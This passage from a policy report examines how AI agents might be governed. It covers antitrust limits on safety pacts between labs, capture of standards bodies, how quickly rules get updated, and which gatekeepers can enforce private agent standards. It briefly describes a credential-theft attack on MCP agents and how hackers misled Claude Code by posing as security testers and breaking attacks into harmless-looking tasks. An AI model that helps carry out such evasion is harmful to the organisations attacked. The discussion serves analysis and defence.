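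An agreement to use the same security test would probably survive this weighing, but an agreement to pause development is much riskier because it limits what the companies produce, much as a cartel does. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. A judge might not accept safety as a defence, since US courts have generally refused to let competitors argue that competition itself is dangerous.

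Companies have little official guidance on when collaborating with competitors breaks antitrust law. US authorities withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024 and did not replace them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained when it asked for guidance on AI safety. The authorities opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted a strong AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). State attorneys general, who can also bring cases, opposed fixed exemptions for sharing information, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement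 Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

This uncertainty probably discourages safety agreements more than commercial ones. A company may accept some legal risk for a joint venture that could earn it $100 million, but a shared safety test brings in little revenue to offset the cost of a lawsuit.

### The cartel charge

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the proposed body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

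Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading laboratories "a cartel by any other name" in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them. He compared the plan to the US regulator giving official status in 1975 to three credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also accused the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

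The rating agencies show the risk of relying on evaluators who depend on the companies they evaluate. But by Gomez's own account, the regulator created the barrier that kept competitors out, so the example also shows a risk of government approval.

There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratories could run a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, pointed to the fierce competition between them and to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the body. A cartel needs to control most of the supply, but customers could turn to Meta or to Chinese open-weight models. Hassabis's tests would also apply first to the companies that proposed them. Gomez has his own interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with those companies.

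The body could still hurt smaller competitors without fixing prices. Suppose its tests cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. If the tests applied only to the most capable models, most small developers would pay nothing. The threshold and the fees would therefore be better evidence of the founders' motives than their public statements are.

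### Which remedies help?

The rule that no interest may hold more than a third of the seats would help prevent industry majorities only if members had to say who pays them. Consultants on JTC 21 don't have to name their clients, and a company can send employees through several countries. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules the European Commission sets for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems. It could still require members to disclose who pays them without excluding anyone.

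Open records have worked better. Wagner could count industry's contacts because the EPA kept them on file, and Shumow and Ferguson found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that have legal effect. The Commission argues that this right does not cover drafts or minutes, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the matter on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman nevertheless asked for more openness.

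Publishing documents does little good if nobody has time to read them, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that civil society groups and small companies lack the money and time for standards work. The EU pays four organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not only those on AI. One of the four, Small Business Standards, leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management and quality management. Such funding directly addresses the shortage of expertise, but the organisations still told the Commission that long procedures and costs held them back.

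Courts are another check, and a stronger one on agencies than on private standards bodies. Someone harmed by a US regulation can usually ask a court to strike it down if the agency ignored the evidence. Someone harmed by a private standard generally has to prove an antitrust violation or some other legal wrong, which took Hydrolevel most of a decade. But judicial review also favours those who can afford it, and it contributes to the information capture that Wagner described because it forces agencies to answer all those comments.

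Companies can still leave under any of these remedies. A law that applies to everyone who sells in a market prevents that if the market is too valuable to abandon.

### Does the evidence favour either regime?

The evidence does not show which of the two regimes is easier to capture. Hydrolevel, Boeing and Dual_EC_DRBG are famous because people discovered what had gone wrong, and successful capture may never come to light. The studies also measure different things. Corporate Europe Observatory counted people on a committee, and Wagner counted contacts with an agency. Neither shows how much stronger the rules would have been without industry's influence. A fair test would compare private and public rules on the same hazard.

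The cases suggest that a private committee is easier to capture. Two men were enough to do it at ASME, while companies that want a weaker regulation usually have to persuade officials who can refuse. But a captured regulation usually does more damage, because firms have to follow it, whereas they can ignore a private standard unless a law or a large customer requires it.

The EU's harmonised standards combine these weaknesses to some extent. Companies help write them in private, and every other company has a strong reason to adopt them because following them brings legal benefits. Much therefore depends on the Commission's final review, and on whether its officials know enough about AI agents to notice what a draft leaves out.

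## Which kind of rule is updated faster?

Private bodies usually publish new rules faster than government agencies, but firms often get years to comply with either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools, went through five versions in under two years, while American workplace-safety standards took nearly eight years on average. But the private bodies that write Europe's AI standards missed their deadline by more than a year, and California passed SB 53 in under nine months.

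### Three ways to measure speed

The speed of updates can be measured in three ways. Drafting time runs from the discovery of a problem to the publication of a rule, the grace period from publication to the date when firms must comply, and the revision gap from one version to the next. A regime can be quick on one measure and slow on another, so a claim that private standards are "faster" means little unless it specifies the measure.

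| Rule | Drafting time | Grace period | Revision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0 (card security) | – | March 2022 to March 2025 (36 months) | 47 months after version 3.2.1 |
| PCI DSS ban on old encryption | October 2014 to April 2015 (6 months) | To June 2018 (38 months) | – |
| IETF protocols | 774 days on average, 1993–2003 | None, because voluntary | Varies |
| 47-day website certificates | January to May 2025 (under 4 months) | In stages to March 2029 (46 months) | About one ballot a month |
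| MCP authorisation | November 2024 to March 2025 (under 5 months) | None, because voluntary | 3 to 8 months |
| US workplace-safety standards | 93 months on average, 1981–2010 | Varies | No fixed schedule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | April 2021 to July 2024 (39 months) | To December 2027 or August 2028 (41 or 49 months) | 24 months to the July 2026 amendment |
| EU standard on quality management | May 2023 to July 2026 (38 months) | Voluntary, with legal benefits from October 2026 | – |
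| California's SB 53 | January to September 2025 (under 9 months) | To January 2026 (3 months) | – |

The drafting times are only roughly comparable because they start at different points. The row on old encryption starts when researchers published an attack. Most of the others start with a first draft, a formal proposal or an official request, when the problem might already have been known for years.

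### Why private rules can take years to bind

The card council has published new versions of its standard at uneven intervals. endoflife.date's *PCI-DSS* lists version 3.1 in April 2015, 3.2 a year later, 3.2.1 in May 2018 and 4.0 in March 2022. Version 4.0 added 64 requirements. In a presentation for the council, *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, Sutcliffe (2023) explains that 13 of them applied to any assessment under the new version, while the other 51 became compulsory only on 31 March 2025. Merchants could keep using the old version until March 2024, so a shop that did the minimum had two years before any of the new requirements affected it and three years before most of them did.

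The PCI Security Standards Council expected to allow organisations two and a half to three years to plan and install new controls, according to its *Updated PCI DSS v4.0 Timeline*. Giving them time is reasonable when millions of businesses have to change their systems, but thieves can exploit the old weaknesses in the meantime.

Even a short deadline can be postponed. In October 2014 Google researchers published an attack on SSL, an old method of encrypting web traffic. Within six months the council issued version 3.1, which barred new systems from relying on SSL or its early successor and gave existing systems until June 2016 to switch. In December 2015 the council postponed that deadline to June 2018, saying that the switch was technically simple but had caused business problems. Merchants could therefore use the weak encryption for 44 months after the attack became public, though the council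 had spent only six of those months writing the rule.

Website certificates show the same pattern. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five certificate issuers voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it, and all four browser makers supported it (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The maximum drops to 200 days from March 2026, 100 days from March 2027 and 47 days from March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025).

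A certificate is accurate when it is issued, but the domain may later change hands, and the previous owner could then use the certificate to impersonate the new one. If domains change hands at random times, the previous owner's certificate has on average half its life left, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. Issuers can cancel certificates early, but according to the Forum's ballot, browsers cannot depend on receiving the cancellation in time.

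Shorter certificate lifetimes also make later rules take effect faster. When the Forum bans a weak kind of encryption in new certificates, existing certificates that use it can remain valid for up to 398 days under the old limit but only 47 under the new one. A standard for agents could similarly require an agent's credentials to expire every few weeks and be renewed only if the agent meets the current rules.

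### Money slows agreement

The economist Timothy Simcoe concluded in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) that commercial interests slowed the IETF as the internet became a business. In a preliminary 2010 version of the article, which covers drafts that IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, he reported that a proposed standard took 774 days on average from first draft to approval.

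Internet technology was also becoming more complicated over those years, which could have caused delays by itself. Simcoe therefore compared standards with other IETF documents that describe an idea or give advice without endorsing it as a standard. These documents go through the same committees and reviews, but companies have little reason to fight over them. If delays grew more for standards than for these documents as a committee became more commercial, the extra delay probably came from companies fighting over whose design would win.

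Simcoe measured how commercial a committee was by the share of its email participants who wrote from company addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which adds 234 days, or nearly eight months. One weakness of the comparison is that drafters could give up on a contested standard and publish it as an ordinary document. Simcoe tried to correct for this by looking at the wording of each first draft, which usually showed whether the drafters meant it to be a standard.

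Standards are delayed because each company holds out for its own design. Every company gains from having a standard, but the one whose design wins also avoids the cost of rebuilding its products. One IETF committee on instant messaging, for example, received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two were fighting over that market. In Simcoe's model, companies agree faster when the winner can compensate the losers, but standards bodies restrict cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust law.

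Standards for agents have had large commercial stakes from the start. A committee of rival AI developers might therefore take longer to agree on a standard than the average in Simcoe's data, unless one company has already written one that the others are willing to use.

### A protocol that changes every few months

The first version of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 5 November 2024, had no general method for checking what an agent was allowed to do. The MCP changelog (2025) shows that the protocol's maintainers added an authorisation framework on 26 March 2025. Less than three months later, on 18 June, another MCP revision (2025) required agents' software to state which server each access token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another. Further versions followed in November 2025 and July 2026.

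The maintainers can also reverse a mistake faster than legislatures usually repeal laws. The March 2025 version let software bundle several requests into one message, and the June version removed the feature 84 days later.

Frequent changes are a burden on people who build on the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, the protocol had no formal policy on removing features before July 2026, and changes could break existing software without warning. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a minimum of twelve months' notice before a feature is removed. The gap between versions has also grown, with the latest taking eight months. Four gaps are too few to establish a trend, but the protocol has close to half a billion downloads a month, so changes can disrupt more users than they could before it was widely adopted.

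MCP changes quickly partly because firms don't have to adopt new versions. Those that dislike a change can ignore it instead of fighting it.

### Why agencies take so long

The best figures on how long agencies take to make rules come from *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's watchdog. It examined 58 major standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. An average of 39 months came after OSHA published its proposal, so more than half of the time passed before most employers and workers had a text to comment on.

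Experts and officials blamed OSHA's slow pace on added procedures, changing priorities and demanding court review. Deadlines seem to help, since the nine standards for which Congress or a court had set time limits took 55 months on average, although Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of them. OSHA has no legal duty to review its standards regularly. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, which has such a duty for air pollution standards, told GAO that it had made their work easier.

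Many of OSHA's rules began as private standards. In its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing consensus standards without following the normal procedure, and hundreds of its requirements still draw on about 200 of them. GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since, despite decades of new machinery. A law that copies a private standard can therefore lose the advantage of faster updates. Nevada's card-security law avoids this by requiring merchants to follow whichever version of PCI DSS is current.

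Legislatures can be much quicker when they agree. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect three months later. Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost 23 months to get a law into force. That is still much faster than the EU, which will have taken more than six and a half years to go from proposing the AI Act to applying the first of its high-risk duties.

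### European standards that held up the law

Private bodies caused part of the EU's delay. The AI Act's high-risk duties are broad, and companies were supposed to have detailed standards to help them comply. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work would probably run into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the duties were due to apply.

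The committee's secretariat gave three reasons: the subject was technically complex and new, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. Openness partly explains the last two. A closed group of experienced engineers might have finished sooner, but it would have had even less claim to speak for the public.

National members of CEN and CENELEC normally comment on a draft standard and later hold a formal vote on the finished text. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to save time by letting some drafts skip the vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft would qualify if it had enough support at the comment stage, and that the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. A real flaw pointed out in those comments could therefore remain in the published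 standard until its first revision.

The first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first building blocks, with standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging to follow. By then the EU had decided to postpone the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied.

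The Commission had proposed the postponement only eight months earlier, so the EU can change a law fairly quickly, although agreeing to give companies more time is easier than agreeing on what to require of them.

### Emergency powers

Some agencies can skip the normal process when the danger is urgent. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, although several other countries had already done so.

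Emergency powers have also worked for software. On 9 December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive on 17 December. It gave agencies until 23 December, two weeks after the flaw became public, to fix or disconnect affected systems exposed to the internet. But the directive covered only civilian federal agencies, and CISA had no similar power over private companies.

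OSHA's experience is less encouraging. It can issue a temporary standard without the usual consultation, but only if it shows that workers face a grave danger and that the standard is necessary. GAO found that OSHA had not used this power between 1983 and 2012, because it struggled to gather the evidence. OSHA issued two such standards during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked the broader one, on vaccination and testing, in January 2022.

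An emergency order is easier to justify when officials can name the product and tell people to stop using it, as with an order to disconnect one faulty agent. An order on how every company must test its agents would be more like OSHA's broad standards, and would probably face the same trouble in court.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. The EU and California both chose the number of computing operations used in training. A common estimate is

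operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

A developer can calculate the number before training starts, and it leaves less room for argument than a test of how dangerous a model is. But it measures the computing that goes into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched with 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. Early in the third year, an equally capable model would fall below even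 the EU's threshold.

Mueller and Yoo use this problem as evidence against regulation. A few months after the veto of SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched leading Western models using far less computing power. Several commentators said the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. Some analysts disputed the reports of how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its models, so R1 alone was weak evidence.

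Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below California's threshold, which suggests the same thing. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations may have lasted better, because a model can exceed it while staying below California's 10^26.

Both laws allow some correction. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A private body could replace the number sooner, but it could just as easily have picked the same number, since the mistake lies in what the threshold measures.

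### Writing a standard too early

Speed can also do harm, as the rivalry between two sets of network protocols showed. In the late 1970s ISO started work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete plan for how computers should communicate, before engineers had much experience of what would work. Many governments backed OSI, and from 1990 the US government told its agencies to buy equipment that supported it.

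The internet's engineers built and tested their protocols first, then standardised what worked. Their network had run on those protocols since 1983. Mueller and Yoo describe OSI as over-engineered because its designers had not allowed for features that people wanted and that had already proved practical. Buyers chose the internet protocols, and the US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

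OSI's failure mostly wasted money. A premature safety standard could be worse, because a company might meet it and wrongly believe that its agents were safe. Mueller and Yoo accept that waiting is risky too, because people are exposed to the danger while engineers experiment. MCP's designers, for example, released a working protocol quickly and added authorisation almost five months later.

The risk of acting too early depends on the requirement. Engineers have decades of experience with access limits, logs and off switches, so a rule that requires them is unlikely to look like a mistake in two years. They have much less experience testing whether an agent will resist instructions hidden on a web page, and a detailed test written today could become useless once attackers change their methods.

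### One flaw under each regime

MCP's July 2026 version closed a security hole that shows how these timelines affect a single company. Suppose a travel agency's booking agent uses an honest hotel service and a weather service run by a criminal.

1. A customer approves access to their hotel account, and the hotel's login server sends the agent a one-time code.
2. The agent is supposed to return the code to the hotel's server in exchange for an access token.
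3. The criminal has confused the agent about which login server it is dealing with, so the agent sends the code to the criminal.
4. The criminal uses the code to try to get into the customer's hotel account.

The remedy is for the login server to include its name in its reply, and for the agent's software to check that name before sending the code anywhere. Researchers described this kind of attack in 2016, and the IETF published the remedy in March 2022. More than four years later, the latest version of MCP made the check compulsory.

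Suppose someone discovers a similarly serious new flaw on 1 January 2027. At MCP's average pace, a corrected version would appear in June. The travel agency could keep using the old version as long as the services it connects to accepted it. If the fix required a new IETF standard, that standard would appear in February 2029, based on the average in Simcoe's data, and it would also be voluntary.

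The certificate rules have the shortest deadline, requiring an issuer to cancel a certificate within 24 hours in some cases, such as the theft of a website's encryption key. The rule would not apply to the travel agency, because this flaw exposes customers' accounts but not the key. The Forum also admits in its own ballot that issuers do not consistently cancel certificates on time.

A new statute that moved as fast as SB 53 would bind the travel agency from 1 January 2028. SB 53 itself would not apply, because it covers developers of large models. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply either, because booking hotels is not on the high-risk list. If the agent screened job applicants instead, its provider would have to meet the Act's cybersecurity duties from December 2027. A government agency working at OSHA's average pace would publish a rule in October 2034. One that could act as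 CISA did over Log4j would have the flaw fixed by mid-January 2027, but no American government agency has that power over travel agencies.

Some duties already apply on the day of the discovery. European data protection law requires any company that holds personal data to keep it appropriately secure, but sets no deadline for fixing a particular flaw. PCI DSS requires businesses to install patches for critical flaws on the systems it covers within a month of their release. If the agent handles card payments and its supplier releases a critical patch on 15 January, the travel agency has until 15 February. The card council wrote this general patching rule before anyone knew about the flaw. If the council had to write a new requirement instead, and gave merchants as long to comply as they got to stop using SSL, the deadline would be September 2030.

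## Who could make an agent's operator follow a private standard?

Several companies can enforce rules about particular things an agent does, but none can make every operator follow a private standard. A card network can refuse a payment, and a website can try to block a visitor. But a business normally doesn't need outside approval for what an agent does to files on the business's own server. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can avoid most of the companies that might enforce a standard.

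### The connection protocols and their foundation

The two main connection protocols now belong to the same organisation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after MCP and two other projects. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the new foundation's eight top-tier members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Agent2Agent, the protocol for communication between agents, joined on 27 August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). By 22 October the foundation had 305 members, including Visa and American Express (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

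The Agentic AI Foundation's members include cloud companies, card networks and leading AI developers, which together could put a lot of pressure on anyone who runs an agent, but the foundation isn't trying to do that. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) describes the group's job as governing protocols that let agents "operate interoperably across platforms". A company can join without promising to test its agents or limit what they can do.

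MCP's development reflects the same priority. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* highlights three changes in the July 2026 version. Servers no longer have to track a continuous session, developers have a standard way to add extensions, and software can find out directly what a server offers. All three make it easier to connect agents on a large scale. The same version closed the login hole described in the previous section, so the protocol's maintainers take the security of the connection seriously. But they leave each company to decide whether an agent should be allowed to change a particular folder.

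### Signed identity

A website has traditionally learned what is visiting it from the user-agent string, a short label that the visitor's software sends with each request. Anyone can send a false label. Engineers at the IETF and several companies have been working on a replacement called Web Bot Auth, which uses digital signatures:

1. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address.
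2. The agent uses the secret key to sign its requests to websites.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare can check such signatures for the websites it serves. But a valid signature only shows that a request came from the key's holder, not that the agent is safe or that a real company is responsible for it.

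Signing also makes an agent easier to block. Suppose shops recognise and turn away half of the agents that hide their identity, so a hidden agent can use 50 shops out of 100. The operator does better by signing if 60 of the shops welcome signed agents and the rest block them, but better by hiding if only 40 welcome them. If shops caught 80% of hidden agents, a hidden agent could use only 20 shops, and signing would be worthwhile even with 40 welcoming shops.

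### Payment schemes

Card companies have moved quickly because agents that shop with customers' cards complicate payment disputes. If a customer denies approving a purchase, the bank needs to know whether the customer, the agent or a thief was responsible.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and replaces the customer's card number with a token tied to a particular agent. The bank can then tell that an agent is paying and can cancel the token without cancelling the card. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, uses signatures like those in Web Bot Auth to show a shop that an approved agent is visiting to buy something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's consent in signed "mandates". One kind covers the exact basket and price, and another sets limits, such as running shoes for under $120, for purchases the agent makes while the customer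 is away.

These schemes protect people from a real harm, and the card networks can enforce their own through the same contracts with banks that they use for card security. They also have a good commercial reason to do so, since fraud by agents would put people off using agents to shop, but the schemes cover only payments.

### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is the private standard that comes closest to covering an agent's behaviour as a whole. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched it in 2025. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The start-up also arranges insurance for certified agents. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that it had obtained this insurance.

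AIUC-1 sets requirements for companies but largely leaves them to decide how to meet them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of control B006, which requires a company to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". An auditor can check that the company has some way of doing this. The company still has to define "unauthorized" for each of its agents and turn that definition into software that blocks such actions.

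Insurance could improve on the card industry's audits, in which a scanning company loses nothing when thieves rob a shop it has passed. An insurer has to pay when a certified agent causes a covered loss, so it has a reason to want strict audits. That incentive applies only to harm that someone discovers and claims for.

A discount on insurance probably won't persuade many companies to adopt a safety standard. The hypothetical deployer from the first section needed another $1.7 million a year to make its standard worth adopting. If it pays $600,000 a year for insurance and certification cuts the premium by a third, it saves only $200,000. But suppose a customer worth $2 million a year in profit refuses to deal with uninsured suppliers, and no insurer will cover an uncertified agent. The deployer will then get certified, mostly because of pressure from the customer.

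### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The centre said it would support industry-led standards and American participation in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols and research agents' security and identity. The NIST draft on agent identity by Booth and colleagues is part of the same effort.

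The government brings companies together, pays for research and publishes guidance, but NIST cannot fine a company that ignores the results. This approach suits a connection standard, since companies already want one. It works less well for a safety standard, for the same reasons that network operators rarely filter forged addresses. Joshi and colleagues see the initiative as a sign that standards written specifically for agents are still some way from complete.

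The table summarises the main private schemes.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main purpose | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | An agent's access to tools and data | Connection | The agent cannot use some tools |
| Agent2Agent | Messages between agents | Connection | The agent cannot work with some others |
| Web Bot Auth | Who sent a web request | Identity | Websites may block the agent |
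| Mastercard, Visa and Google payment schemes | Whether a customer approved a purchase | Preventing fraud | Shops or banks may refuse the payment |
| AIUC-1 | Security, reliability and other risks | Safety | The company may lose customers or insurance |

AIUC-1 is the only scheme that is mainly about safety in general, and it has no penalty of its own beyond withdrawing the certificate. The other schemes include useful precautions, but each covers only the connection or payment it was designed for.

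### Possible gatekeepers

Browser makers can force certificate issuers to follow rules because an issuer's certificates are useless to its customers if browsers reject them. No company has that much power over agents. Six kinds of company have some, but each can see or block only part of what agents do.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can cut off | What it would lose | How to get round it |
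|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions and requested actions | The model | Fees | Use another model |
| Cloud host | Accounts and computer use | Servers | Rent | Use another host or private hardware |
| Card network | Card payments | Those payments | Transaction fees | Pose as the customer or pay another way |
| Website | Visits to its pages | Access to those pages | Sales | Hide the agent's identity |
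| App store | The app and its permissions | Sales through the store | Commission | Offer the agent on the web |
| Insurer | Applications, audits and claims | Insurance | Premiums | Go without insurance |

Model providers are best placed to see what an agent is doing. Before an agent deletes a file, for example, it usually has to send a request to the model to determine its next step, and the provider's computers process that request. A provider could also act quickly by closing a company's account, which would stop every agent the company runs on that provider's models.

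But a provider may not know whether an action is allowed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers told the model they worked for a security company doing legitimate tests, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic noticed and banned the accounts, but only after some attacks had succeeded. A provider would have even more trouble spotting an agent that edits the wrong customer's file, because the request would look like ordinary office work.

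Checking customers' identities would help a provider ban repeat offenders. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why companies that use a model are harder to identify than companies that train one. A cloud company can easily identify a developer that rents many chips for a long training run, but a model provider receives a constant stream of small requests, many of them from other software.

Cloud hosts see less of what their customers do. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its review had relied on its own business records and that it had not looked at the customer's content. Hosts have a strong reason not to read customers' files, because companies would be reluctant to rent servers from a host that routinely did so.

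A customer can also move to another host. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, which took it offline, but Parler returned about five weeks later on a different host. An agent is usually much easier to move than a social network because it has less data and fewer users.

App stores have power over phone apps. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get a user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. In 2019, Apple cancelled a certificate that Facebook had misused to distribute a research app. Facebook's internal apps stopped working on its employees' iPhones until Apple restored the certificate about a day later. But an agent that handles a company's invoices runs on a server and may have no app. Even if it has one, the store reviews the app, not each action the agent takes.

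Insurers have gained some influence because ordinary policies may no longer cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims over generative AI. A company whose insurer uses them may have to buy separate cover, and the new insurer can ask for an audit first. But a very large company can pay for its own losses, and a start-up with little to lose may go without insurance.

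The card networks' power also depends on knowing that an agent is involved. If an agent types its user's saved card number into an ordinary checkout page, the network sees a normal online purchase. Agents can also pay with stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Losing access to card payments would be a severe penalty for a shopping agent but would not affect one that writes software.

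### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website owners have fought harder than any other gatekeepers to keep agents out. In August 2026, a US appeals court limited one of their legal means of doing so.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity went ahead and chose not to send a user-agent string that would have told Amazon an agent was active. Amazon still detected and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then deliberately changed the string to get past the block.

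In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon's site during the case. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold, then overturned it on 4 August. The court's rulings bind federal courts in California and eight other western states.

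The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without permission. Amazon argued that Perplexity did so because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, which acts much more independently than an ordinary browser. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without Apple itself visiting the shop's website.

The court sided with Perplexity. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user's computer contacted Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never did, so the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

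The court also worried that if Amazon was right that Perplexity had broken into its computers, ordinary shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of helping. It doubted that Congress had wanted that. The hacking law is mainly a criminal law, and courts must read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused.

In 2016, the same court had ruled the opposite way, holding that Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts, broke the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the court had assumed in that case that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook, and had focused on whether it had permission. The new opinion treats the earlier case as different and leaves that ruling in force.

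### What websites can still do

The ruling concerns a temporary order and two hacking laws, and it does not give agents a right to enter websites. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers wrongs like negligence and trespass. It also said that a company might count as accessing a website if it had more control over its agent than the evidence showed Perplexity had.

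The Assistant works through a browser on the user's own computer, but many agents run a browser in the developer's data centre, so the developer's computers contact the website directly. A court could reasonably treat those agents differently. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that courts will have to look closely at what each provider does, which could make cases expensive and their results inconsistent.

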